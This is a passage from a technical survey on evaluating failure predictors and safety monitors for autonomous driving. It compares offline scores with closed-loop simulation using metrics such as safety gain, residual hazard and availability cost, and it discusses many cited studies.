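The failure label measures how far the model's driving is from the human's, so the human's driving counts as perfect. The curve therefore always reaches zero failures at 100% manual driving. If the human drove badly, a model that drove better would be marked as failing.

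In a simulator experiment described in *GuardAD* (2026), an experienced driver hit a pedestrian who suddenly ran into the lane in 35% of 20 trials. DriveLM, a driving model built on a language model, had a collision rate of 65%, which fell to 40% with an added safety program. But only the human drove in the simulator. The researchers scored the software offline, and counted a collision as avoided if the software issued a stop command at any time in the last 2.5 seconds. Even a command issued a tenth of a second before impact would have counted, so the comparison favours the software.

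Training results also provide indirect evidence. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) reports that a driving model trained to copy human takeovers succeeded in 75.3% of difficult simulated scenarios, while one trained on a refined version of the same takeovers succeeded in 81.6%, so the human reactions could be improved.

An immediate takeover is no more realistic. Hecker and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that a driver who rarely has to act will struggle to keep paying attention. Too short a warning can lead to overreactions and even collisions, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). Even a program that takes over without delay can be too late. In the simulations in *RoG-DAgger* (2026), the expert planner that took over still hit the road user that had triggered the takeover in 11.1% of cases.

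The assumption that handovers are harmless is especially doubtful when they are frequent. The budget curve doesn't rule out a predictor that gives the human control for a quarter of a second, takes it back and hands it over again. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose *ADAS-TO* dataset covers 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers, call takeovers a key safety vulnerability of current driver-assistance systems.

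*ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that more help can make driving worse, though the helper was a language model and not a human. The paper tested a fast planner that received guidance from the language model at fixed intervals, in closed loop and on 14 types of scenario. The best interval ranged from every frame to every 50 frames, and in one type the car drove best without any guidance. An offline budget curve cannot show this harm, because on that curve each extra handover either removes a failure or changes nothing.

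Suppose, for example, that the human prevents 80% of the failures handed over, but the handover causes a new failure in 5% of the moments that would otherwise have been safe. In the invented recording, the 250 handovers then prevent 96 failures and cause 6 or 7, for a net reduction of about 90 instead of 120. If the human drove the whole way, 40 of the original failures would remain and 40 new ones would occur, whereas the offline curve shows no failures.

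*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) derives the break-even point for AI agents, and the same formula applies here. If an intervention rescues a share *r* of failing cases and spoils a share *d* of safe ones, it does more harm than good when the chance of failure is below *d*/(*r* + *d*). With the invented rates, that is 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. A supplier who raises the budget to include moments below this threshold makes the car less safe.

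The frozen recording causes errors in both directions. It can hide failures because the driving model's own errors never build up. For example, *LaWanle* shows that the driving models that most often went straight on at junction turns in closed loop lost fewer points on turns in the offline test NAVSIM than two models that almost always started the turn. If a budget curve is based on the offline errors, most of its manual driving could go to the wrong driving model's turns.

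A driving model might correct a bad plan as it gets closer to a hazard, so an offline failure would not have led to a crash. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested this possibility with obstacles in the road. On frozen scenes, the planned path ran into the obstacle 58.1% of the time at locations seen in training. When the researchers let the car approach a stopped vehicle and replan repeatedly, the problem got worse. This result supports the offline label, at least for this kind of failure. The recording can also make the safety gain look too small, because a human who brakes once may prevent a whole series of later errors, but the curve requires a separate handover for each.

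### Choosing a threshold

These problems matter less when the supplier only wants to compare thresholds for the same predictor and intervention. Suppose one threshold catches 90 failures and a lower one catches 120. If the human prevents 80% of them in both cases, the true numbers of prevented failures are 72 and 96, so the lower threshold is still better. The ranking can be wrong if the lower threshold gives earlier alarms, which are easier to act on, or adds enough handovers to cause new failures.

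A car can't rank moments that haven't happened yet, so the supplier also has to turn the budget into a fixed threshold beforehand. A threshold that gives 25% manual driving over the whole dataset could give almost none on a motorway and 60% in a city centre. The supplier should therefore choose the threshold on one set of drives and check the share of manual driving for each type of road on other drives.

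The ceiling on the safety gain is useful even without a predictor. If 5% of moments are hazardous and the operator can provide human control for only 1% of driving time, no predictor can remove more than 20% of the failures. To remove more, the operator needs a better driving model or more human time.

*CoSel* (2026) chose a threshold from recorded runs. Its selector replaces a driving model's plan with another when the predicted risk exceeds a limit. The researchers call this limit a risk budget, but it caps the risk of each plan, not the share of time the selector is in charge. They replayed 8,338 recorded decisions from 53 simulated scenarios, in which 8.7% of the original plans would have touched another road user. For each limit, they counted how many of the 11 scenarios with a contact the selector flagged beforehand, how early it did so, and how often it raised a flag in the six scenarios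 without a conflict. They chose a limit of 0.3.

They then ran the selector in closed loop on other scenarios and examined 31 collisions that still happened. In 27 of them, the predicted risk had exceeded the limit and the selector had already acted. All 27 would have counted as prevented in an offline budget curve.

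## The case for measuring safety in closed loop

A car can crash despite a correct alarm because of a weakness in its brakes, its fallback controller or the software that decides whether to act on the alarm. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road in which a safety monitor requested braking, but the car's software kept the original plan and the car collided. The monitor's request would still count as a success in a recall score.

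A monitor's safety benefit also depends on the controller it is paired with. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that could trigger emergency action. They found that further training could make the controller safer but the vehicle less safe. As a hypothetical example, suppose the controller alone would cause 100 crashes and the monitor prevents 80, leaving 20. After more training, the controller alone would cause only 60, but the training has mostly removed the errors that the monitor was good at catching. The monitor now prevents only 30 crashes, leaving 30.

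A developer could discover this from recordings by rescoring the monitor on the retrained controller's errors. But recordings are no longer enough once the monitor's alarms change how the car moves.

### How an intervention invalidates the labels

Suppose the car from the earlier example leaves the road at second 12 of a simulated drive. The evaluator labels seconds 10 to 12 as a failure and everything before as safe, then repeats the drive with the failure predictor switched on. The predictor raises an alarm at second 9 and the car brakes, so the labels after second 9 no longer apply. At second 12 the car is moving slowly and is still short of the bend, so the failure label doesn't describe it. The safe label at second 9.5 doesn't either, because it was assigned to a car that wasn't braking.

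The same problem affects logs from cars already running a predictor. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) label an intervention as correct if the car would otherwise have violated a safety condition. The log shows what happens without an intervention if the predictor raises no alarm and nothing intervenes later, but if the car brakes and stays safe, the log doesn't show whether it needed to brake.

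In their made-up log, two interventions in nearly identical situations get different labels. In one entry the car is 23.1 metres from an object and closing at 7.5 metres per second, and the intervention counts as correct. In the next it is 22.4 metres away and closing at 7.3 metres per second, and the intervention counts as a false alarm. Both leave about 3.1 seconds to contact. The labels differ because the evaluator reached different conclusions about what would have happened without braking. Every alarm in the log needs such a conclusion, so the precision of the alarms depends entirely on these reconstructions.

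A simulator can show how a drive that never took place might have gone. Salako and Muhammad describe how Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated runs of the controller and then replayed them with the safety monitor enabled. For data from public roads, other researchers have simulated the path the car would have taken, along with possible reactions from other road users. Salako and Muhammad warn that the results depend on the simulation model. Closed-loop evaluation therefore relies on its own assumptions about how cars and people move, some of which an evaluator can check separately.

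### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues provided a general way to score a predictor by its consequences in 2022. The evaluator gives every possible state of the car and its surroundings, *z*, two scores. The safety score *s*(*z*) is low in a collision, for example, and the mission score *m*(*z*) is high when the car is making progress. Starting from time *t*, the evaluator adds up the scores of all later states until the end of the run at time *T*:

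safety return: *S* = *s*(*z*ₜ₊₁) + *s*(*z*ₜ₊₂) + … + *s*(*z*_T)

mission return: *M* = *m*(*z*ₜ₊₁) + *m*(*z*ₜ₊₂) + … + *m*(*z*_T)

These sums depend on how the car drives, so the evaluator needs them for the car alone, for the car with the predictor, and for an ideal car whose perception never errs. Averaging over the situations that the car is likely to meet gives the three measures:

safety gain = average of (*S* with predictor − *S* alone)

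residual hazard = average of (*S* ideal − *S* with predictor)

availability cost = average of (*M* alone − *M* with predictor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the average of (*S* ideal − *S* alone), the total hazard of the car without a predictor. This sum should therefore be the same for every predictor tested on the same car in the same situations, so readers can quickly check a published table by comparing the sums.

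Guerin and colleagues assume that the ideal car, which has perfect perception, behaves safely. Residual hazard therefore excludes any crash that perfect perception would not have prevented, such as one caused by bad planning.

The definitions also don't specify how to obtain the later states. An evaluator can simulate them or replace the sum with a rule applied to a single recorded moment. Guerin and colleagues allow both because simulating every consequence is often impossible.

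### When the safety gain is only recall

A common choice is the safety score used for the budget curve. This score is 0 if the driving model is wrong and no alarm sounds, and 1 otherwise. The matching mission score is 0 if an alarm sounds when the driving model is right, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the driving model errs on *E* of *n* moments and the predictor raises an alarm on *A* of those. Without the predictor, the average safety score is (*n* − *E*)/*n*. With it, the average is (*n* − *E* + *A*)/*n*. The safety gain is the difference, *A*/*n*. Dividing it by the error rate gives

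(*A*/*n*) / (*E*/*n*) = *A*/*E*

which is recall. By the same steps, the residual hazard divided by the error rate is the share of failures missed, and the availability cost divided by the share of correct moments is the false-alarm rate per safe moment.

At the middle threshold in the first section's invented table, the predictor catches 40 of 50 failures in 1,000 moments and raises 95 false alarms. Dividing these counts by 1,000 gives a safety gain of 0.04, a residual hazard of 0.01 from the 10 missed failures, and an availability cost of 0.095. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate of 0.05 returns the recall of 80%, so under this rule the new terms add no information about crashes.

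### A pedestrian test scored in two ways

Guerin and colleagues applied both approaches to the same drives in the CARLA simulator. In each one, a car travels down a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An object detector searches the camera image for pedestrians, and the car brakes if the detector finds one in a danger zone ahead.

The car stops if either of the failure predictor's two checks raises an alarm. The first raises one when image contrast falls below a limit, as it might in fog or with a blurred camera. The second looks for implausible detections, such as an object that suddenly appears in front of the car.

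The researchers ran the scenario 53 times, with 220 frames per run. They corrupted the camera images with twelve kinds of fault, including smoke, rain, sun flare, missing blocks of pixels and shuffled colour channels, and applied most of the twelve at several strengths.

They first scored the predictor on detection errors, using the rule above. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. They then scored it on accidents, with a safety score of −1 for each frame in a collision and a mission score of 1 for each frame in which the car moved. The last column below is the safety gain divided by the total hazard.

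| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Scored on accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |

The predictor prevents half of the accidents but also eliminates 80% of the driving. Someone who looked only at its detection errors would conclude that it removes most of the hazard with little downside.

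The safety gains of 0.187 and 0.075 are not directly comparable, since one is a share of frames and the other a share of runs. The percentages in the last column are a fairer comparison, but the 50% is based on few accidents. Accidents happened in about eight runs (15%), and the predictor prevented about four of them. If the predictor had a 76% chance of preventing each accident, independently of the others, it would still prevent four or fewer out of eight about one time in ten. The fall from 76% to 50% is therefore only weak evidence that the offline score overstated the safety gain.

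The rise in availability cost from 0.065 to 0.800 is too large to be due to chance, but it depends heavily on a simplification. The run ended when the car stopped, and every remaining frame counted as lost driving. Suppose a false alarm stops the car at frame 40 of 220, and it could safely move off again 30 frames later. The real loss is 30 frames, or 14% of the run, but this rule counts all 180 remaining frames, or 82%.

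A penalty of 0.800 would be about right for a car that has to wait for someone to restart it, but it is much too high for a car that can resume on its own. The offline figure of 0.065 is too low because it counts only one frame for each false alarm. It also counts nothing for an alarm on a real detection error that would not have led to an accident, whereas the closed-loop score counts the driving lost to that stop.

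Other simplifications favour the predictor. The simulated car stops from one frame to the next, while a real car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres even after the brakes engage. Stopping early also counts towards safety, whatever the reason for the stop, so a timer that stopped the car at the first frame would have prevented every accident. An availability cost of 0.800 means that the predictor took away an average of 176 of the 220 frames, so the car moved for at most 44 on average. In some runs the car may have stopped before the pedestrian stepped out, in which case the predictor avoided an accident without detecting any danger from the pedestrian.

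Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap for a drone making an emergency landing in a city. The drone picks candidate landing zones from a low-resolution image, and the predictor checks each one in high resolution. If the predictor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. On 420 images, the predictor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when the researchers counted the unsafe zones it rejected. When they compared the zones the drone finally chose, the gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212, so the predictor removed only about a third of the hazard.

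The main reason to measure safety in closed loop is that rejecting a good zone can force the drone into a worse one. Counting rejected unsafe zones ignores that harm. The comparison used still images and no simulated flight. An evaluator can therefore sometimes include the effect of an intervention without simulating it, if the intervention is one final choice among known options.

### The same names without a closed loop

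Later researchers adopted the three measures, often with the rule for single moments. A "safety gain" in a results table may therefore not be based on a count of accidents.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a predictor from readable rules about weather, time of day and image quality. They tested how well it recognised recorded road images in which an object detector had missed something, and compared it with a program that raises alarms at random. The random program had the highest safety gain, 0.202 against 0.018 for the readable rules, but also a much higher availability cost, 0.236 against 0.014.

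Salvi and colleagues repeated the test with a stricter failure label, which counted only missed cars in a region directly ahead. The readable rules caught none of these failures, so their safety gain was 0, with an availability cost of 0.032. A predictor that never raised an alarm would have had the same gain and an availability cost of 0. They attribute the low gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector is unreliable. That explanation is reasonable, since only about eleven such failures were left in the test images, but it means the test provides no evidence that the predictor prevents collisions.

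Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every method if the researchers scored them all on the same images. The totals also differ in the paper's table for all missed objects, where they are 0.396 for the random program, 0.414 for the readable rules and 0.475 for a neural network.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guerin, tested predictors for a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). They treat each image independently and define the three measures as shares of images. The program was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. Three predictors together had a safety gain of 0.097, a residual hazard of 0.105 and an availability cost of 0.311.

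No aircraft flew an approach in this test, simulated or real. The 0.311 means that in 31.1% of all images, the program found the runway correctly but the predictors rejected the image anyway. If the rejected images are scattered, the aircraft might get a usable one a moment later, but if they come in long runs, the pilots might have to abandon the landing. The measure would be the same in both cases. It also isn't comparable with the 0.800 from the pedestrian test, which measures lost driving time.

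Tests with real vehicles may not produce a closed-loop safety score either. In *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure*, Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues (2023) tested a predictor called FailureNet in a miniature city with one-tenth-scale cars. FailureNet monitors how a car approaches an intersection and can warn crossing traffic if the car seems faulty. They introduced faults such as noisy steering, a shifted lane line and excessive speed, and also had a human drive recklessly.

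The researchers tested each method for three minutes per type of driving, with one normal car and one faulty car, and reported how often it classified the driving correctly. The two best versions of FailureNet reached 84%. The researchers left out predictions made immediately before and after a collision, and they didn't report how many collisions the warnings prevented.

The trial still showed that a predictor can be much less accurate live than on held-out recordings. One of the two best versions was right 98.4% of the time on the recordings, but its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when it ran live. A simpler neural network, only one point behind on the recordings, fell from 97.4% to 74%.

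### An early test in which the predictor took control

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, a method for training driving models with less help from an expert. The method includes a failure predictor, called a safety policy, which took control of a simulated car.

The driving model steers and brakes from a single camera image. Its teacher is a rule-based program that gets the true positions and speeds of all cars from the simulator rather than from a camera. The predictor uses the driving model's internal signals to predict whether the model's steering differs from the teacher's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference exceeded this limit in about a fifth of the training images. Whenever the predictor predicts such a difference, the teacher drives.

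Zhang and Cho used a racing simulator with seven tracks for training and three for testing. Each test ended after three laps or when the car left the track. They measured the number of completed laps, the damage per lap from bumping into other cars, and the steering error.

The driving model performed poorly on its own after ordinary training. The researchers report that it "works perfectly" when the predictor can switch control to the teacher, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of retraining on situations the predictor had flagged, the driving model drove perfectly without help.

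This is a closed-loop result because each switch changed where the car went next. It shows that a failure label based on steering error can be good enough to keep a car on the track. However, the test was small, with at most nine laps on empty tracks and nine in traffic, and the fallback controller had perfect information, which no real car has.

Zhang and Cho don't report what happens if the teacher takes over at random for the same share of the time. On empty tracks, the teacher drove 7.11% of the time, or about one frame in fourteen. A teacher that steered on every fourteenth frame, whatever the situation, would also keep bringing the car back to the middle of the lane. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the success came from predicting failures and how much from regular help by an excellent driver.

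### Paired runs and four comparisons

An evaluator can separate these effects with paired runs and a few extra conditions. The safety gain in crashes is the number of runs in which the predictor prevented a crash minus the number in which it caused one, divided by the number of scenarios. The same pairs also give the rescue and harm rates.

Pairing also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose a car runs the same 1,000 scenarios with and without the predictor. It crashes 100 times without the predictor and 55 times with it, because the predictor prevents 50 crashes and causes 5. The standard error of the difference of 45 is about 7 crashes. With different random scenarios for each condition, the standard error would be about 12, and matching the paired test's precision would take more than two and a half times as many runs.

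The table adds three further conditions to these 1,000 scenarios, again with invented numbers.

| Condition | Crashes | Extra travel time |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 100 | 0% |
| Random alarms at the same rate | 90 | 6% |
| Predictor | 55 | 6% |
| Perfect predictor | 40 | 1% |
| Fallback controller always on | 30 | 60% |

The safety gain and the loss of availability are both measured against a baseline with no predictor. A predictor that can't improve on that baseline shouldn't be used in the car, however good its recall.

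The evaluator should compare the predictor with random alarms of the same number and duration, because a car that brakes more often may crash less even if it brakes at arbitrary moments. Here random alarms prevent 10 crashes and the predictor prevents 45, so 35 of those come from choosing the right moments. In a scripted scenario where the pedestrian always appears at the same time, the evaluator should also test a timer that triggers the alarm at a fixed time.

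The evaluator can simulate a perfect predictor by using the runs without a predictor to find which scenarios end in a crash and when. The evaluator then reruns the scenarios and triggers the intervention only in those that crashed, say two seconds before impact. Forty crashes still happen because the intervention can't prevent them with two seconds of lead time. The real predictor leaves 55 crashes, so better prediction at that lead time could remove at most 15. The developer would gain more from working on the fallback controller or on earlier warnings.

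Running the fallback controller all the time shows how safe it is when it never has to take over in a dangerous situation, and how much longer trips take. If it crashed more often than the driving model, frequent handovers to it would probably be harmful. The car wouldn't need a driving model or a predictor if the fallback controller were both safer and nearly as fast.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports such comparisons for simulated robot arms, not cars. The researchers saved the complete simulation state at many points in a task and restarted it from those points with different interventions, 128,340 times in all. In the main comparison, an alarm made the robot stop and start the task again, and the researchers calculated the penalty from the recorded runs.

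The study compared real predictors with never intervening, random alarms at the same rate, a perfect detector and a timer. Across 15 combinations of predictor and test set, conventional scores for detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. None of the combinations showed better outcomes than never intervening, and only 5 did better than random alarms. The perfect detector beat never intervening on all four test sets, so the method could identify a useful predictor.

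When the researchers deliberately reversed a predictor's output, it beat random alarms on all four test sets. Beating random alarms is therefore not enough to show that a predictor helps, and an evaluator also needs a baseline without one. The figures may not carry over to driving, because every failure in these tests was a robot running out of time, and restarting a task is much easier than undoing a crash.

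Paired runs also require a simulator that can reproduce a run exactly. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored 3,000 saved states and confirmed that the arm moved as before each time. A stricter check found mismatched camera input in some restarted runs, which they had to repeat. A similar fault in a driving simulator could cause or prevent crashes independently of the predictor.

Two shortcuts reduce the simulation needed to run the full set of conditions. Developers who compare several predictors can reuse the runs without a predictor and those with the fallback controller always on. Both runs of a pair are also identical until the first alarm, so the evaluator can find that alarm by running the predictor on the recording of the baseline run. If only 200 of the 1,000 scenarios draw an alarm, the evaluator needs to re-simulate only those 200, starting from the alarm.

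## Whether predicted errors correspond to crashes

A failure predictor trained on driving errors can prevent crashes only if those errors tend to come before crashes. Most offline labels measure how much the driving model's output differs from the human driver's actions, and that difference can be a poor measure of danger.

Suppose the human drives at 30 metres per second on an empty motorway and the driving model plans to drive at 28. After three seconds, the planned position is six metres behind the human's, and the gap averages about three metres over that time. Advani and colleagues would label this a failure under their two-metre threshold, although the car would only arrive a little later.

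Suppose the car is on a narrow country road at 20 metres per second, with 60 centimetres between its side and the centre line, and the planned path points one degree too far towards the oncoming lane. The car drifts sideways at 35 centimetres per second, crosses the line in under two seconds and is 45 centimetres into the oncoming lane after three. The average gap is half a metre, so the same label counts the moment as safe, but the error could be fatal if a lorry is coming the other way.

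One error can also be more dangerous than another of the same size. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of a car that merges into the lane on its left or the lane on its right. Both paths can be equally far from the human driver's, even though only one lane has another car in it.

Such cases prove that prediction errors do not always correspond to crashes, but they do not show how often this mismatch occurs. Most evidence on its frequency comes from studies that test driving models both offline and in closed loop to check whether the models with smaller errors also drive better.

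### Steering errors and driving success

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-Based Driving Models*, by Codevilla, López, Koltun and Dosovitskiy (2018), was an early study of this kind. According to Aich and colleagues, it found only a limited correlation between offline errors and the share of routes the driving models completed in the CARLA simulator. The study covered two simple towns and looked only at steering.

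Two of its error measures did better than the rest. The quantized classification error sorts each steering command into left, straight or right, and counts how often the driving model's command and the human's fall into different groups. The thresholded relative error counts a frame as wrong if the steering error is more than a tenth of the human's steering angle. A one-degree error is therefore acceptable when the human steers 20 degrees, but not when the human steers two.

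Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with 82 driving models on 36 longer CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Their main closed-loop measure was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions.

| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Quantized classification error | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.56 |
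| Uncertainty-weighted error, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, ensemble | 0.80 |

In a straight-line fit, the thresholded relative error accounts for 31% of the variation in driving score (the square of their correlation), so most of the variation had other causes.

The last two rows use a new measure, which multiplies each error by the driving model's uncertainty at that moment. The uncertainty is estimated with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, the same two methods that Grewal and colleagues used to predict failures. The result suggests that errors made while such a predictor's output is high harm the driving more than other errors do.

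The 82 models are all variants of one design, TransFuser, and Aich and colleagues created some of them by switching off 10 to 30% of the network at random while it drove. That would make a model both more uncertain and worse at driving, which could produce the correlation by itself. But when they took all the uncertainty weights from a single model, the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on which model they used. The new measure also combines several errors with optimised weights. If Aich and colleagues optimised these on the same 82 models, the correlation of 0.69 is somewhat too high.

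Small vehicles were also tested in the real world. In short tests with traffic lights and crossing objects, the weighted error had the highest correlations. On longer outdoor routes, the plain error in steering and throttle correlated better with the driving score.

A correlation doesn't distinguish harmless large errors from dangerous small ones. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) examined both by testing three steering networks in more than 700 simulated scenarios, which took about 350 hours. Large offline errors always led to severe safety violations in closed loop. But many safety violations happened without a large offline error, because small errors accumulated as the car drove.

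The first finding seems to contradict the motorway example because the networks controlled only the steering, so a harmless difference in speed could not count as an error. A driving model that also chooses its speed and lane can differ safely from a human in many more ways.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as types of road or weather, under which the two kinds of test would agree reliably enough for a developer to skip the simulation. Under every set of conditions they found, the probability of agreement was 71% or lower.

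### Scoring the plan instead of its distance from the human

NAVSIM, the benchmark described in the first section, scores a planned path on whether it would hit another road user, leave the road or come too close to a collision, and on progress and comfort. It doesn't penalise a plan merely for differing from the human driver's.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for eight driving models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short CARLA routes. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two benchmarks was 0.90. For seven models, the paper also compares the closed-loop score with the distance between the model's path and the human driver's. A perfect correlation would be −1, since smaller distances should go with higher scores. The paper reports −0.36, but the figures in its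 table give −0.14. With only seven models, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

The 0.90 correlation is encouraging, but with eight models a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. It also reflects general driving quality more than crashes. The Bench2Drive score penalises slow driving, and progress was the part of the NAVSIM score that correlated with it most strongly (0.83). The collision part correlated at only 0.45, partly because all eight models already scored close to the maximum on it. SafeDrive had the best offline collision score but came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for excessive caution.

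More recent results are much less favourable to NAVSIM. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) tests driving models in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets and renders them from the car's current position. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres from its route. Otherwise, the score depends on progress.

| Driving model | NAVSIM score, offline | AlpaSim score, closed loop | Runs with an at-fault collision or road departure, of 433 |
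|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 142 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 124 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 196 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 60 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | about 30 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 127 |

The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.6, so the models with better offline scores mostly did worse in closed loop. This is weaker evidence against offline scoring than it seems. The two best models in closed loop had trained in AlpaSim, and Gao and colleagues used these same 433 scenes to develop their own model, Lao Siji. Openpilot is a driver-assistance system that can't turn at intersections. The other three models rank in the same order on both scores. Lao Siji is a version of openpilot with further training, which raised both scores. But it still scores lower offline than three models that do far worse in closed loop. Gao and colleagues attribute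 part of its closed-loop gain to practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which NAVSIM hardly tests.

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the relation between offline and closed-loop scores changes with the length of the drive, using five driving models in 421 scenarios converted from NAVSIM. The offline score, which covers four seconds of planned driving, was informative about four-second closed-loop runs, but the correlation fell rapidly for runs of 8, 12 or 16 seconds. A newer version of one model, DiffusionDrive, had better NAVSIM results than the original but a lower closed-loop score over eight seconds (29.8 out of 100, compared with 43.3).

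These findings are compatible with the 0.90 figure. Wang and colleagues compared designs, and they acknowledge that the versions of a design tested on the two benchmarks may have been trained on different data. Gao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues moved trained models into a new simulator without retraining them. Unfamiliar images cause some of the resulting loss in performance, although Zhao and colleagues found that they could largely correct for this and that the main problem was how the models choose their plans.

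### What follows for failure predictors

All of these studies rank driving models. None ranks failure predictors, and the results don't carry over automatically.

Prediction error can correctly rank driving models by how often they crash without showing when a given model is about to crash, which is what a failure predictor has to identify. Suppose model A makes large errors on 1% of frames, model B makes them on 5%, and B crashes more often. The offline score ranks the two models correctly. But if both mostly crash by drifting slowly into parked cars, with only small errors on each frame, a predictor of large errors will warn at the wrong moments.

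Conversely, harmless differences in speed could dominate every model's average error and make the ranking worthless, even though each model's large steering errors still come just before its crashes. A weak correlation between average error and crashes across driving models is therefore a reason to doubt a failure label, but it doesn't prove that the label is useless for predictors.

The results of Ul Haq and colleagues are easier to apply, because they compare errors and violations scenario by scenario. They suggest that an alarm on a large steering error would usually be justified, but that a predictor of large errors would miss many crashes however well it predicted them:

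recall for crashes ≈ share of crashes preceded by a labelled error × recall for those errors

If 40 of 100 crashes follow a labelled error and the predictor detects 80% of such errors, it warns of 32 crashes, plus any others it flags by chance, even though its offline recall is 80%. The share of crashes that follow a labelled error depends only on the label and the driving model, so an evaluator can estimate it once by running the driving model in a simulator without a predictor.

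The decay that Zhao and colleagues found may matter less for predictors than for driving models, because a predictor usually has to look only two or three seconds ahead, where the offline scores were still informative. But the offline test starts from the human's position on the road, while in closed loop the driving model may already have been drifting for a minute when the critical three seconds begin.

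### Counting only the errors that raise the risk

Defenders of offline evaluation can accept all this and still keep their method by changing the label if it counts the wrong errors.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) monitors a driving system in which one module forecasts where other road users will go and another plans the car's path around them. The forecasts are often wrong, but most of the errors don't matter. Suppose the system forecasts that a nearby car will continue straight ahead. If that car instead turns right, into the self-driving car's path, the error is dangerous. If it turns left, away from the path, the forecast is just as wrong, but the road is clearer than expected.

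The method uses the planner's cost function, which is a number that rises as the situation gets worse, for example because another car is close or the time to a collision is short. It works as follows:

1. The forecasting module produces a number of possible futures for each road user, say 20.
2. For each future, the planner calculates the cost at each coming moment. This gives 20 predicted costs per moment.
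3. When that moment arrives, the system calculates the actual cost from where the road users really are.
4. If the actual cost is higher than nearly all of the 20 predicted costs, the monitor raises an alarm.

In the example, suppose the predicted costs range from 1 to 5. The right turn triggers an alarm because its actual cost is 9, while the left turn, with a cost of 0.5, does not. The right turn would not trigger an alarm if the forecasts had already included it, because the predicted costs would also have been high and the planner would have taken them into account.

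The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. The actual cost counts as anomalous if it lies in the top 5% of the costs that the forecasts imply. If the monitor draws 59 futures and raises an alarm only when the actual cost is at least as high as all 59 predicted costs, a false alarm requires the actual cost and all 59 predicted costs to be below the top 5%. The probability of that is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.85%. If the monitor raises alarms more readily, the same kind of calculation limits the missed anomalies instead. The two limits always add up to 100%, so the method can't give a strong guarantee on both.

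Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 260 driving scenarios, which they divided into 2,568 forecasting windows. They labelled about 3.5% of the windows as containing a harmful forecasting error. The table gives each method's results at its best threshold.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Recall | False-alarm rate (per safe window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with forecasts | 0.946 | 92% | 8.4% |
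| An earlier test for worsening cost | 0.932 | 94% | 18.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 86% | 17.3% |
| How unlikely the forecast made the actual movement | 0.693 | 76% | 45.9% |

The method in the last row measures forecasting error without regard to its consequences, and it performs much worse than the others. The two methods that use the change in cost perform similarly, so most of the improvement comes from using cost at all.

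A second test, which used no labels, supports the same conclusion. Farid and colleagues ran the methods on 527 recorded scenarios in which a human drove without a collision. The method based on forecasting error flagged 58.5% of the material, while the cost-based monitor flagged 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on its setting.

These results support changing the label, but they don't establish a link to crashes. Farid and colleagues judged which errors were harmful from plots of the actual and forecast paths. When they set the monitor to miss fewer than 5% of anomalies, it missed 13.9% of the errors they had marked by hand, because a cost in the top 5% isn't the same as an error a person considers harmful, and neither is the same as a collision. Harmful errors are also rare, so only about 28% of alarms would be correct even at the best threshold in the table.

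The monitor needs a system with explicit forecasts and an explicit cost function, which a network that turns camera images directly into steering may not have. It also compares costs only once the other car has started to move unexpectedly, and the area under the ROC curve doesn't show how much time is left by then.

### Forecasting the safety measure itself

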